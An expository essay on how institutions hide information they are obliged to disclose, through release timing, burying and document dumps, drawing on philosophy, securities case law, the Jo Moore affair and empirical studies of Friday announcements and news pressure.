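# Release timing, document dumps and information overload as ways of concealing information

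## How information can be published and still stay hidden

An institution can publish a fact and still keep it from the people whose job is to check the institution's conduct. It can release the fact when few of them are looking, put it deep inside a long document, or send so much material that nobody gets through it. Journalists and lawyers know these practices by names such as "Friday news dump" and "document dump". They matter wherever one party has to answer to another, as a company does to its shareholders, a ministry to a legislature, a litigant to a court, and lately an AI system to the people who supervise it. Here, an *overseer* is anyone with the task or the right to examine another's conduct.

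Most rules about openness deal only with access, requiring a company to file a report or an agency to hand over a record. Accountability also requires somebody to notice the fact, understand it and act on it, for example by questioning a minister or voting against a merger. In *Accountability, trust and informed consent in medical practice and research*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill (2004) asked whether duties of transparency are more than duties to disclose, which overlook the need for genuine communication. In *Transparency and the Ethics of Communication*, O'Neill suggested that transparency rules may fail to improve trust or trustworthiness because they set a one-sided standard for communication.

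### Attention as the scarce resource

The idea that making information accessible does not ensure that people notice it goes back at least to *Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World* (1971), by the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon. Simon argued that information uses up its recipients' attention, so an abundance of information makes attention scarce.

In a lecture that Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload Thoughts from Herb Simon* (2015) reprints at length, Herbert Simon argued that most of the cost of information falls on the recipient. He used to suggest that friends work out what the *New York Times* cost them once they counted the hours spent reading it. This matters for concealment because a sender can double the length of a report at little expense, while every careful reader has to spend time on all the extra pages.

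A new office or computer in an organisation reduces the demands on everyone else's attention only if it takes in more information than it gives out. By that standard, an agency that forwards all its files to a legislature adds to the legislature's work, even if its staff see this as openness.

Simon treated overload as a design problem and was fairly relaxed about people's ability to cope with it. His father's rule, never to sign anything in front of a salesman, gives the reader a day to find the flaw in the argument. But when facts compete for attention, a sender who can influence that competition can publish a fact and still keep it obscure. The rule about salesmen also doesn't help overseers who can't wait, such as shareholders with a meeting on Thursday.

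### Release timing, burying and flooding

Suppose a transport ministry must by law publish every safety inspection result within thirty days. Its inspectors find that the smoke fans in a busy rail tunnel do not work. Parliament will vote on the ministry's budget next month, and the minister would prefer not to discuss the broken fans before the vote.

*Release timing* means choosing the date or hour of a disclosure by how much attention it will get. Suppose a ministry has an inspection report ready on a Monday but posts it eleven days later, at six in the evening before a long holiday weekend. The report is one page long, clearly titled and easy to understand, but hardly anyone visits the website to read it.

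*Burying* means placing an unwelcome fact among so much other material that readers are unlikely to find it. Here the ministry publishes on an ordinary Tuesday morning, but the fan test appears on page 412 of a 600-page infrastructure review, in a table headed "airflow variances".

*Flooding* means sending an overseer so much material that the overseer has no capacity left to examine anything, whether or not the sender is hiding a particular fact. For example, a parliamentary transport committee with two researchers might ask about tunnel safety and receive 40,000 maintenance files from the ministry. At three minutes a file, reading them would take 2,000 hours, about a working year for one person, while the ministry could export them in an afternoon. During that time, the researchers would not be examining the ministry's rail contracts or other work.

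Each tactic needs a different remedy. A good search tool can defeat burying, since there is one fact to find and the searcher may guess the right words, though probably not a term like "airflow variances". It helps less against flooding, where the committee may not know what it is looking for. It does nothing against release timing, because the report was never hard to find. Returning to the report after the holiday would help, provided the vote has not yet taken place.

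A *document dump* is a large, poorly sorted or late delivery of documents to someone who asked for them or is owed them. It can bury one fact or flood the reader, and delivering it on a Friday evening can also hide information through timing. Burying and flooding both exploit *information overload*, in which receiving more material leads a reader to process less of it or make worse decisions. Economists have built formal models of why a sender would deliberately cause overload.

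### When a release counts as concealment

Plenty of publications are badly timed or far too long without anyone hiding anything. A release conceals when three conditions hold together:

1. **Duty.** The sender has a duty to inform the overseer, or claims to be doing so.
2. **Reduced notice.** The form or date of the release lowers the chance that the overseer will notice the fact, compared with another form or date that the sender could easily have used.
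3. **Motive.** The sender chose that form or date because the news is unwelcome.

The duty condition excludes people who don't owe anyone an explanation, such as a couple who announce their divorce over a holiday weekend. It does cover a company that voluntarily publishes a "transparency report", because the company claims to be informing the public.

Concealment of this kind is most similar to withholding, in which the sender never releases the information, as when a ministry puts an inspection report in a drawer. *Lying and Deception*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, notes that the philosopher Thomas Carson's book on the subject gives separate definitions of withholding information, concealing it and keeping someone in the dark.

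The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) sets out the traditional definition, on which a liar makes a statement to another person, believes it to be false and intends the other person to believe it. Every sentence in the ministry's release is true, so the ministry has not lied. Some writers define lying much more widely, to include any behaviour whose function is to deprive others of true information, and on that view all three tactics could count as lies. The drawback of the wide definition is that it groups these tactics with ordinary lies, which an overseer can expose by comparing the statement with the facts. That check doesn't work here because the release contains no false statement.

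A speaker can also mislead with true statements, which philosophers call paltering. In the encyclopedia's example, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary answers truthfully that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks, but leaves out their date the night before, so John falsely believes she hasn't seen him. By contrast, a committee that never reaches page 412 usually has no belief about the smoke fans.

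Whether that is deception is disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists it as an open question whether deception must aim to create false beliefs or can consist in preventing true ones. Carson, in *Lying, deception, and related concepts*, defines deception roughly as intentionally causing false beliefs, and treats preventing people from acquiring true beliefs as a separate concept. The ministry's holiday release falls under the second concept.

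A sender can cross this line without writing anything false. If the ministry normally announces serious failures on its front page, a committee that sees no announcement may conclude that the tunnels are safe. Greco (2017), in *Questions Raised on Required Clarity of Disclosures in SEC Filings*, describes a 1977 American case, *Blanchette v. Providence & Worcester*. A company described its scaled voting rules in the summary and body of a prospectus, the document that offers securities to investors, but mentioned only in a footnote to the financial statements that those rules were no longer valid. A federal court in Delaware found the description misleading despite the footnote.

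An honest report on a technical subject, such as tunnel ventilation, may be too hard for most lay readers to follow. When no plainer version exists, this is not concealment, because the reduced-notice condition compares the release with one that the sender could easily have made instead.

### Strategic and inadvertent opacity

In *Managing Opacity*, the communication scholars Stohl, Stohl and Leonardi (2016) split visibility into three attributes. Information is *available* if someone has recorded and stored it. It has *approval* if law, custom or conscience leads its owner to let others see it. It is *accessible* if outsiders know that it exists, understand how it is classified, have the skill to interpret it and can reach it without too much effort.

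One example is the pay of professors at American public universities. State law had long made the figures public, but a citizen had to know about them, travel to the statehouse, find the right department, check out a binder and read through it. The figures were barely accessible until the states put them online. Another example is the library of the London School of Economics in the early 1970s, where one of three catalogues listed books in the order in which they had arrived.

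Stohl and colleagues proposed that, past some point, raising all three attributes of visibility makes it harder for outsiders to follow how an organisation reached its decisions. They called this the transparency paradox and described two routes to it. In *inadvertent opacity*, the quantity of material hides important items without anyone planning it. In *strategic opacity*, an actor who wants to hide something but is bound by disclosure rules or norms deliberately makes more information visible so that readers spend their effort on the wrong parts. In terms of the three conditions, the two routes differ in motive, but they can look identical to the reader.

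The paper is a conceptual argument. Stohl and colleagues drew a curve that rises and then falls, but they did not measure one, so the paper does not show how much disclosure is too much. Their definition of accessibility also complicates the paradox. It includes effort, and a fact among thousands of files takes a lot of effort to find, so it may not be very accessible by that definition. The paradox is easier to defend if accessibility describes single items. Each of the ministry's 40,000 files can be one click away even when there are too many for anyone to read.

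They also did not treat strategic opacity as always wrong, since vagueness can help hold an organisation together. That seems right when colleagues are smoothing over a disagreement, but it is harder to accept when the reader is a safety regulator. The duty condition is meant to distinguish the two cases.

### Hard cases

An honest agency might post all its files in the order in which staff created them. It has a duty to inform, and the disorder makes each fact harder to notice, but nobody chose the disorder to hide bad news. This is inadvertent opacity, and it would be unfair to call it concealment. That judgment can change over time, because the disorder becomes a choice if journalists complain that they cannot find the failed inspections, a clerk could build an index in two days, and the agency's managers, who have enjoyed the lack of scrutiny, decide to leave the files as they are.

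A whistleblower who leaks 200,000 unsorted files also leaves readers with more than they can handle, but the whistleblower wants people to find the bad news, not to hide it. The leak's size may still help the exposed institution, even though the institution did not cause the overload.

Firms that disclose too much because they fear lawsuits are the most difficult case. The US Supreme Court addressed this problem in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a dispute over what a company must tell shareholders before a vote. A lower court had required companies to disclose every fact that a reasonable shareholder "might" consider important. In the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, Justice Marshall warned that such a low threshold could lead frightened managers to "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". The Court instead required companies to disclose a fact only if a reasonable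 shareholder very probably *would* consider it important when voting.

A manager who pads a filing purely for fear of liability is not concealing anything. In practice motives mix, and a lawyer who adds forty pages of remote risks may also be pleased that the one real problem is now harder to find. A useful check is where the firm would have put the same fact if it had been good news. If contracts won go on the first page and contracts lost go in the notes, fear of lawsuits does not explain the difference.

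A genuine delay leaves the same evidence as deliberate release timing. For example, the laboratory may have returned the fan measurements on the afternoon before the holiday, with the thirty-day deadline expiring at midnight. The ministry would then have had no choice of date, and the motive condition would not be met. But it could easily have repeated the announcement the following week, and probably would have if it wanted people to read it. A single late release is rarely enough to show whether the timing was deliberate.

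Outsiders can observe motive less easily than duty or reduced notice, and with an AI system it is unclear what would count as a motive. American courts partly avoid this difficulty with the "buried facts" doctrine. In *Werner v. Werner* (2001), the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit explained that under this doctrine a disclosure is inadequate if its presentation conceals or obscures the information. A company might, for example, hide a fact in a voluminous document or release it in pieces that a reasonable shareholder would not put together. Because the doctrine depends on the effect on a reader rather than the sender's reasons, it is easier to apply than the three-condition test, but it can also apply to disclosures that are unintentionally confusing.

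### The defence that everything was public

A sender accused of concealing information by the way it was released can give the obvious answer that nothing was hidden, because everything was public.

1. To hide a fact from people is to stop them from learning it.
2. The sender published the document that contains the fact, and anyone may read it.
3. People who may read a document are able to learn any fact in it.
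4. So the sender stopped nobody from learning the fact, and hid nothing.

Permission to read files does not guarantee that someone can learn what is in them, because reading takes time. The committee's two researchers might manage 2,000 of the 40,000 files before the vote. They could have read any one of the files, but not all of them, and without a clue to the right file, only reading them all would have guaranteed that they found the fan test. After the scandal breaks, the minister can correctly say that the file was there the whole time, but that would have helped only someone who already knew where to look.

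The SEC, the US securities regulator, made much the same case to a federal appeals court in 2004. Investors in a Merrill Lynch technology fund had complained that the fund did not tell them about Merrill's investment banking work for companies whose shares it held. The trial court dismissed the claims, in part because the information was already public. As proof, it cited the investors' own spreadsheet, compiled from public filings, which showed that Merrill had such ties to about a third of the companies. The investors replied that the spreadsheet had taken 245 hours of professional work and $7,000 in software services, and answered only one question about one fund.

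The SEC said that its filings database, EDGAR, received over 100,000 documents a year. At the 1997 average of 75 pages each, that is over 7.5 million pages. It argued that investors should no more be expected to know all of this than everything in the Library of Congress.

That argument came from the investors' side, but it rested on earlier rulings. In 1993 the same appeals court held that even information sent to shareholders need not count as reasonably available to them if the truth is "buried in unrelated discussions". In *Mcmahan & Co. v. Wherehouse Ent., Inc* (1990), the Second Circuit judged disclosure by whether it could accurately inform buyers, rather than by its literal truth.

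The defence sometimes succeeds, and two decisions by the Delaware Court of Chancery, made about two weeks apart in March 2017, suggest when. In *Columbia Pipeline*, shareholders objected that nobody had told them their company's financial adviser, Goldman Sachs, owned a stake in the buyer. The court was satisfied that Goldman had reported the stake in a 319-page filing. In *Vento v. Curry*, a company had left its adviser's financing fees out of the document it sent to shareholders. The company's lawyers said a reader could take a $14.025 million line item from one table, find a 40 percent share about 100 pages into an older filing, and multiply the two to get roughly $5.6 million. The court blocked the vote until the company fixed the disclosure.

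Greco finds the two rulings less inconsistent than they look. The filing in *Columbia Pipeline* was a standard form where investors could reasonably expect to find an adviser's holdings. Goldman also held more of its client than of the buyer, so there was no serious conflict of interest to report. In *Vento* the fees bore directly on a conflict, and nothing directed the reader to the older filing. The reader's skill also matters. Delaware Litigation's *No Equitable Relief for Missed Notice of Meeting* (2006) describes a court that disliked an inconspicuous notice in a press release but refused to help those who missed it, since a diligent reader, especially a professional hedge fund analyst, would have seen it. An expert who knows the customary place to look may therefore be able to learn a published fact that almost no one else could.

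A better reply for the sender admits that reading takes time and effort, but points out that if the ministry has to pick out what matters, it decides what the committee sees. An official who would bury a failed inspection would just as readily write a flattering summary, whereas a raw release at least leaves the selection to the reader. The worry about summaries is realistic. Stohl and colleagues describe how organisations brief chosen audiences early, with a favourable framing, so that those audiences barely examine the full announcement because they think they already know its contents. They also cite a 2014 finding by the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington that companies' voluntary reports of their political spending differed significantly from the legally required filings, and in effect obscured them.

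This is a good objection to summaries that replace the record, but it is weaker against a sender who publishes the whole record and also points to the unwelcome fact. A reader can check that pointer in a minute instead of spending a year on the files. The raw release also involved selection, since somebody at the ministry chose the order of the 40,000 files and the heading "airflow variances".

Readers cannot easily check what a pointer leaves out, and *Werner* shows how much that can be. The Werner ladder company told shareholders about a stock plan for managers in its 1991 annual report and again in the accompanying letter, and the judges found this adequate. The letter described the plan as less generous than many others of its kind. The disclosure documents referred to "key employees" but did not reveal that only ten people would benefit, all of them officers and members of the Werner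 family.

One solution is for someone other than the sender to select the important information. *Democracy Beyond Disclosure* (Bruno, 2017) argues that mandating disclosure is rarely enough, and proposes adversarial practices for checking unjustified secrecy, with a central role for people who interpret what institutions release. In the tunnel example, opposition researchers, rail unions or reporters would be motivated to search the files for bad news, but they would still have 40,000 files to search and only a few weeks before the vote.

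## Releasing bad news when few people are watching

On the afternoon of 11 September 2001, Jo Moore, a political adviser to Britain's transport secretary, emailed colleagues that it was now "a very good day to get out anything we want to bury". Evans (2021), in *'A good day to bury bad news'*, puts the email at 2.55pm London time, less than an hour after the second plane hit the World Trade Center. Alun Evans, who ran the department's communications, didn't see it because officials were busy closing the airspace over London. Moore suggested releasing news of councillors' expenses, an increase in payments to local councillors that the department was legally required to announce and expected the public to dislike. The announcement came out the next day, according to PR Watch's *British PR Adviser Used Attacks To Bury Story*.

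Moore was reacting to an unforeseen event, but the Blair government also had a system for foreseeable ones, known as the Grid. *Keeper of Alastair Campbell's 'news grid' leaves No 10* (McSmith, 2011) describes it as a running diary of every department's forthcoming announcements. Blair's communications director, Alastair Campbell, asked a civil servant, Paul Brown, to set it up about a year after the 1997 election. Brown also kept track of big sporting and television events, and would phone a minister's office to say a press conference had to move.

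Most of this work was meant to attract attention. Campbell (2013), in *Cameron's speech timetabling shambles underlines his DNA problem*, recalled that the main event of each day had to serve one of the government's strategic goals. A later example, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Next Week's Grid* (2020), lists announcements for each day of a week in October, including arts grants and a delay to school exams on the Monday. On the Thursday, the Treasury was due to publish figures on government-backed loans, and the entry includes a warning about criticism of the expected losses from default and fraud. Planners who use such a diary to keep good news from clashing with a cup final can just as easily use it to schedule bad news for the same day.

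People who release bad news rarely write down their motives as Moore did, so researchers have had to look for patterns across thousands of releases. They have found fairly good evidence that governments and companies time bad news for when few people are watching, but the evidence that they gain anything by it is more mixed.

### Executive orders and news pressure

An American president can direct the federal government by executive order, without a vote in Congress, and can choose the day to sign it. In *Media Attention and Strategic Timing in Politics*, Djourelova and Durante (2019) used the 1,647 orders signed between 1979 and 2016 to test whether presidents preferred to sign on days when other stories dominated the news.

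To measure this, Djourelova and Durante used *news pressure*, the airtime that the evening news gives to its top three stories. The main American networks' evening bulletins last about half an hour, so if three stories take up most of that time, little remains for an executive order. They calculated news pressure for each network and day from an archive of television news, then took the median across networks.

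Signing an order can also be a top story and so cause the news pressure. They therefore removed every item that mentioned executive orders, and any item from the day before a signing to the day after it that contained keywords from that order. They then adjusted for the shorter bulletin. For example, when President Obama signed an order on stem cell research in March 2009, reports about stem cells did not count towards news pressure. They also had to drop 11 September 2001, because the bulletins that evening ran far beyond half an hour.

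Big stories crowded out coverage of executive orders. When news pressure was five minutes higher around a signing, the networks gave the orders 75% less airtime.

Presidents also seem to have taken advantage of this by signing orders just before heavy news days, though only under divided government, when the other party held a majority in Congress. In those periods, the chance of a signing was 2.3 percentage points higher, from a base of about 10%, when the next day's news pressure was five minutes higher. With an increase of that size, most orders were probably not timed around television news.

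The pattern disappeared when the president's own party controlled Congress. A president has less reason to avoid news coverage in those years. Djourelova and Durante found that, under divided government, coverage of executive orders was associated with a rise of about 0.7 percentage points in disapproval of the president. They found no change otherwise.

The timing pattern appears only when Congress is hostile, which is hard to explain if presidents simply do more business around big scheduled events, such as summits or campaign dates. However, periods of unified government make up only about a quarter of the days in the sample. The result also comes from the orders a president would most want to keep quiet, which were orders that the Associated Press news agency reported and that dealt with subjects on which Congress and the president had recently disagreed. Routine orders about government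 operations showed no such timing, and neither did orders that the press had discussed before the signing.

Djourelova and Durante then asked what kind of news filled the bulletins, since a president can plan around an inauguration but not an earthquake. They used a dictionary of emotional associations to sort news items by whether they contained more words associated with anticipation or with surprise. Signings were correlated with high news pressure from anticipated stories but not from surprising ones. They also checked 286 days with a major mass shooting, earthquake or terrorist attack. These events raised news pressure, but presidents were no more likely to have signed an order the day before.

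That last check is stronger evidence against coincidence than against opportunism, since someone like Moore acts after the disaster has happened. However, signings were also no more common on days when surprising news already filled the bulletins, or on the day after. The evidence therefore suggests that executive orders are timed by planning ahead, as with the Grid, rather than by reacting to events, as in Moore's email.

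Presidents would have reason to look to the next day's news because its reports on their orders were more negative, even though the networks gave orders about twice as much airtime on the day of signing. First-day reports more often carried the president's own statements, while second-day reports were more likely to include reactions from Congress.

### Israeli attacks on the eve of big news days

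In *Attack When the World Is Not Watching?*, Durante and Zhuravskaya (2015) had earlier applied the same method to attacks by both sides in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict between 2000 and 2011. They measured news pressure on three American networks, excluding stories about Israel or the Palestinians. Deadly Israeli attacks were more likely, and killed more people, when American news the next day was full of other stories.

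Several details are consistent with deliberate timing. The pattern was absent during the Second Intifada, the Palestinian uprising that lasted until February 2005. During the uprising, deadly attacks occurred on about two days in three, and Israel had little freedom to wait. The pattern appeared in the calmer years afterwards, but only for attacks that were likely to look bad abroad, such as those with heavy weapons or in densely populated areas. About 68% of the attacks with heavy weapons killed someone, compared with 34% of all Israeli operations.

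The big stories on the day after an Israeli attack were mostly foreseeable. On days of very high news pressure, 12% of headlines contained words suggesting a natural or human-made disaster if there had been an attack the day before, compared with 46% if there had not.

The timing was again aimed at the following day. Durante and Zhuravskaya coded 582 television reports and found that reports from the day of an attack and the day after were equally likely to give the number of victims. The next day's reports were much more likely to include the victims' life stories, interviews with their relatives and footage of funerals, partly because local custom is to bury the dead the day after they die.

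Palestinian attacks showed no such timing. Durante and Zhuravskaya had not expected a clear result, because publicity that hurts the Palestinian cause abroad may help armed groups find recruits at home, and because several independent factions carried out the attacks. The contrast is still useful, because if busy American news days coincided with more fighting for some unrelated reason, one would expect attacks by both sides to increase on those days.

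In both studies the government chose when to act, which determined when the news came out. That gives it more freedom than the transport ministry with the broken smoke fans, which can only choose when to publish. But delaying action has drawbacks, which is probably why Israel put retaliation ahead of timing when the fighting was heavy.

### The dispute over Fridays

Companies are easier to study because they must report their earnings every quarter and analysts publish forecasts beforehand, so researchers can measure how bad the news was by comparing the two. *Investor Inattention, Firm Reaction, and Friday Earnings Announcements* (DellaVigna and Pollet, 2005) used announcements from January 1995 to June 2004 to test the old belief that companies tend to release bad news on Fridays.

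They began with a model in which some investors are distracted on the day of an announcement and learn the news only later. For each unit of news, the share price at first moves by

(1 − *b*) / (1 + *R*),

where *R* is the return on a riskless asset and *b* is the weight that distracted investors have in setting the price. With nobody distracted, *b* is zero. Suppose *b* is 0.2 and *R* is small enough to ignore. Bad news worth a dollar a share then takes about 80 cents off the price at once and the other 20 cents later. Distraction changes when the price falls, but the total fall is the same.

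The immediate response to earnings announcements was 15% weaker on Fridays than on other days, and the delayed response was 60% larger. The delayed part made up 60% of the total response on Fridays and 40% on other weekdays. Companies seemed to know this, since earnings they announced on a Friday were 45% more likely to fall short of analysts' expectations.

Roni Michaely, Amir Rubin and Alexander Vedrashko thought the market responded weakly to Friday announcements because of the companies that made them, not because of the day. *Are Friday Announcements Special?* (Vedrashko 2016) describes their test, which covered earnings, mergers, dividend changes, share repurchases and new share issues. They compared companies that had made at least one Friday announcement with companies that never had, using only announcements made from Monday to Thursday. The market responded less to the Friday announcers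 on each of those days, whereas the two groups should have drawn the same response if Friday itself distracted investors.

Comparing all Friday announcements with all others therefore mixes two kinds of company. When Vedrashko and his co-authors looked only at companies that sometimes announce on Fridays, they found that the market responded the same way to those companies' news on Fridays as on other days.

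This is a serious problem for the original result, but it may not settle whether the Friday effect exists for earnings announcements. DellaVigna and Pollet had argued that differences between companies were unlikely to produce both a weaker immediate response and a stronger delayed one. Michaely reported in a Tinbergen Institute seminar abstract that the effect for earnings vanished once each company was compared with itself. But Chapple, Duong and Truong (2021), in *Are Friday announcements special in a continuous disclosure environment?*, write that this correction removes the effect in American data for every kind of announcement except earnings.

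Michaely, Rubin and Vedrashko (2016), in *Further evidence on the strategic timing of earnings news*, found that companies release their worst earnings news on Friday evenings, and that these announcements are followed by insider trading in the direction of the news and by the largest delayed price movements. Friday evening may therefore be a good time to hide bad earnings, even if Friday in general is not.

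All of this evidence relies on share prices as a sign of attention, but they move for many other reasons. *Market (In)Attention and the Strategic Scheduling and Timing of Earnings Announcements* (deHaan, Shevlin and Thornock, 2015) measures attention more directly. For 120,165 announcements from 2000 to 2011, it counts news articles, times how quickly analysts updated their forecasts and, where data were available, looks at downloads of company filings and Google searches.

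When companies reported after the stock market closed, there were 7% fewer articles and 19% fewer downloads, and analysts updated their forecasts 7% more slowly. Google searches did not change. On the busiest reporting days, there were 12% fewer articles and 30% fewer downloads, and the other two measures fell slightly. Attention was generally no lower on Fridays than on other weekdays. Only 7.6% of announcements came on a Friday, so each had less competition, and deHaan and colleagues point out that analysts and fund managers often work long hours and weekends.

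Companies nevertheless released bad news at all three times. The average earnings surprise, meaning actual earnings minus the analysts' forecast, was 70% lower after hours, 100% lower on the busiest days than on the slowest, and 190% lower on Fridays. Bad news was most concentrated on Fridays, the only one of the three times when attention did not fall. deHaan and colleagues concluded that managers either mistakenly expect less attention on Fridays or choose them for some other reason.

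Kasznik and Kremer (2014), in *The Strategic Timing of Management Earnings Forecasts*, found a similar puzzle in 21,843 earnings forecasts that companies issued between 1995 and 2007. Companies volunteered more bad forecasts, but not more good ones, on days when the Federal Reserve announced interest rates or the government published its monthly employment report. The employment report usually comes out on the first Friday of the month, so Kasznik and Kremer compared those Fridays with ordinary ones. Bad forecasts were more common on the report Fridays, and ordinary Fridays had fewer forecasts of either kind than other days.

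But share prices responded to these forecasts just as they did to forecasts on quiet days, both immediately and later. Kasznik and Kremer suggest that managers may be thinking about lawsuits, because a company can argue that it did not cause the fall in its shares if the whole market moved on the same day. In line with this, the pattern of timing was stronger at companies with a higher risk of litigation. It was weaker when executives were about to receive stock options. Those executives had a reason to make the bad news clear, because options are worth more if the share price is low on the day of the grant.

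Professional investors are hard to distract, and a Friday release may work better on the general public. Marginal Revolution's *Release Bad News on a Friday* (2019) quotes a study of the alerts that health regulators issue about newly discovered side effects of drugs. People shared Friday alerts 34% less on social media, and 23% to 66% fewer news articles mentioned them. The objection about selection could apply here too, if regulators tend to leave less urgent alerts until Friday. If the effect is real, it harms patients whether or not anyone meant to hide the alert.

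### Why a delay can be enough

The sender can gain from delaying the news even if it comes out in the end. When a vote is due, as in the tunnel example, the delay only has to last until the vote is over.

Even without a deadline, a story that gets attention late often gets less of it. A broadcaster has room for a story the day after it breaks, but usually not two weeks later, when it is no longer news. A president who signs an order on the eve of a big event benefits because fewer viewers see members of Congress complaining about it, even though the members themselves will certainly hear of it.

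In DellaVigna and Pollet's model, a manager who cares only about the long-run share price gains nothing from timing, since the price ends up the same either way. A manager who cares about the price this quarter should release any news below a certain quality on a day when many investors are distracted. deHaan and colleagues list further reasons to prefer a slow fall in the price, since a sudden drop can bring hostile press coverage, a halt in trading or a lawsuit. They also cite earlier work showing that boards were more likely to force out the chief executive after poor performance at companies with more media coverage.

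Managers usually know the news before they pick the date. According to deHaan and colleagues, most companies finish their accounts within about ten days of the end of the quarter, while the typical company sets its announcement date about two weeks after the quarter ends, two weeks before the announcement. Changing the time costs almost nothing because a press wire charges the same at any hour. A manager might therefore try releasing bad news at a quiet time even with little confidence that it works, which could explain some of the bad news on Fridays.

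### When others know the habit

Moore's email leaked within weeks and drew far more attention to councillors' expenses than an ordinary announcement would have. In February 2002 newspapers reported that Moore had tried to schedule an announcement for the day of Princess Margaret's funeral, and quoted an email from Martin Sixsmith, who had replaced Evans, refusing to allow it. According to Hansard (2002), the official record of debates, the transport secretary, Stephen Byers, told the House of Commons that Sixsmith had sent no such email. By then Byers had announced that Moore and Sixsmith were resigning. Byers himself resigned in May, and the government broke up the department.

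Stanley, in *Jo Moore and Martin Sixsmith*, calls the affair a storm in a teacup and blames bad relations between Moore and the press office. But a reputation for burying news made the funeral story easy to believe. Years later, according to the law magazine The Justice Gap, journalists cited Moore's memo in a complaint accusing the Home Office of hiding damaging disclosures behind the publication of a murder inquiry. They also complained that documents arrived too close to their deadlines, a tactic that can work on any day.

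Investors and reporters can also use companies' known timing habits to find bad news. In *Don't File on Friday*, Simmons (2014) mentions a website called Footnoted, which searched companies' end-of-week filings for embarrassing material for a regular feature called the Friday Night Dump. Johnson and So (2019) found in *Time Will Tell* that companies that scheduled their earnings announcements later than expected went on to report worse news than those that scheduled them earlier, so investors can learn something from the date alone.

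deHaan and colleagues saw this happen with Fridays. When a company said that it would report on a Friday, its shares tended to fall in the days around that notice, before anyone had seen the earnings. A manager who chose Friday to soften the blow may simply have brought part of it forward by two weeks.

They found no such immediate fall when companies scheduled a report for after hours or for a busy day, and I think this is because many other companies use those slots. About 45% of all announcements come out just after the market closes, mostly for ordinary reasons, so a company with bad news does not stand out. About 82% of companies change the weekday of their announcement at least once in any given year, so a change is not unusual either. A slot stays useful for hiding bad news only while plenty of companies with ordinary news also use it, and few of those announce on Fridays.

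Being found out may also matter less than one would expect. deHaan and colleagues examined companies with a history of suspicious timing and found that their announcements still received less attention after hours and on busy days. An investor can know that a company does this and still have many other reports to read that evening.

### Release dates fixed in advance

The most direct remedy is to take the choice of date away from the sender, as many governments do for official statistics. Under Britain's Code of Practice for Statistics, producers should announce release dates in advance and publish at a standard time, normally 9.30 in the morning. In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget's Statistical Policy Directive No. 3 requires agencies to publish a yearly schedule for the main economic indicators, such as employment and inflation. Officials elsewhere in the executive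 branch must also wait a set period after each release before commenting publicly on the figures.

Under such rules, an agency commits to a release date before it knows whether the news will be good, so it can't hold back a poor employment figure until the evening before a holiday. If it needs to move a release, the change is visible and people can ask why. The transport ministry's thirty-day deadline, by contrast, let it choose a release date when it already knew about the fans.

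Australia also limits the choice of date, through continuous disclosure rules that require listed companies to publish important information promptly. Chapple and colleagues found no sign that Australian investors neglect Friday announcements, and credit the rules with making disclosure more timely. That is plausible, but if most of the American Friday effect was an illusion, its absence in Australia is weak evidence that the rules work.

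Fixed calendars also leave officials considerable discretion. They cover regular statistics, but most unwelcome facts reach the public in other forms, such as an inspection report, an audit or a reply to a legislator. Ministers can't move the employment figures, but they can arrange a bigger announcement for the same morning. A published calendar even makes such timing easier, because anyone can see in advance which days will be busy. The companies in Kasznik and Kremer's study could look up the dates of the eight scheduled Federal Reserve meetings and the monthly employment reports well in advance, and they issued more of their bad forecasts on those days.

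A release calendar also controls only when results are published. If the ministry had to publish its inspection results at 9.30 on the first Tuesday of every month, it could still put the fan test on page 412.

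## Why a sender who must disclose adds irrelevant material

Suppose a reader has time to open 500 documents and picks them at random. If the sender delivers 5,000 documents and one of them is damaging, the reader has a 10% chance of finding it. Adding 45,000 irrelevant documents reduces that chance to 1%.

A sender with more damaging documents can offset the added risk of discovery by sending more irrelevant ones. A reader who checks 500 documents at random out of 50,000 has a 1% chance of finding any particular one. If ten of the 50,000 are damaging, the reader has about a 10% chance of finding at least one, the same as with a single damaging document among 5,000.

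A larger delivery can also give the reader a good reason not to look at all. At three minutes a document, opening 500 takes 25 hours. Suppose the transport committee would give up 1,000 hours of its researchers' time to learn that the smoke fans in the tunnel don't work. A 10% chance of learning this is worth 100 hours, so the committee should spend the 25. If the chance is only 1%, it is worth 10 hours, so the researchers should do something else, which leaves them no chance of finding the fan test.

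Few readers pick pages at random, and someone with a tip or a good search term can have a much better chance of finding the damaging page than these odds suggest. But irrelevant pages still clearly help a sender who has to hand that page over, especially if adding them takes almost no effort.

### A reader with limited attention

In 2018 the economist Petra Persson published a formal model of this problem. A consumer is deciding whether to buy a product, and the seller profits from the sale whether or not the product is any good. The consumer gains *G* if the product turns out well and loses *L* if it turns out badly. Without further information, the consumer buys if the probability of a good outcome is above

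*L* / (*G* + *L*).

If a good product is worth $100 to a consumer and a bad one costs them $300, they buy only if they are more than 75% sure the product is good. A consumer who starts out 80% sure will buy unless they learn something that changes their mind, which Persson calls an opt-out rule. A consumer who starts out 60% sure follows an opt-in rule and buys only if they learn something that persuades them. The seller wants the second consumer to study the product closely, because they might find a reason to buy, but not the first, who would buy anyway and could only be put off.

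The transport ministry is in the second situation when parliament intends to pass its budget unless it finds something alarming. If the ministry instead wanted money for a new tunnel and parliament was inclined to refuse, the ministry would have good reason to be brief and clear.

In the model, the sender can first send *cues*, short pieces of accurate information that help the reader decide what to study. Sending a cue takes effort, and so does reading one. The reader then studies a few topics in depth. Persson sets the limit at two, but the results hold for any limit that is small compared with the number of topics available.

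Attention to one topic leaves less for others, so a sender who fears attention gains when someone else attracts it. This is why a minister might welcome a big news day.

### Overload that nobody intends

Persson first considers many senders whose proposals vary in quality. Every sender wants the reader's attention, so none is trying to hide anything. The result depends on the cost of sending a cue.

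When cues are very expensive, nobody sends any. As the cost falls, senders with good proposals start sending them, because a good proposal is more likely to win the reader over. At this stage the reader is better off than before and doesn't have to read the cues, since only senders with good proposals pay to send them.

If the cost falls further, senders with poor proposals join in. The reader now has to read cues to tell good proposals from poor ones, and is worse off despite having more to choose from. Eventually there are so many poor proposals that reading another cue hardly ever turns up a good one, so the reader stops reading cues and picks proposals at random.

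In Persson's Proposition 2, as the cost of sending approaches zero, the reader receives more cues but eventually processes fewer of them, and the reader's expected payoff rises and then falls. This result matters more now that AI has made text so easy to write.

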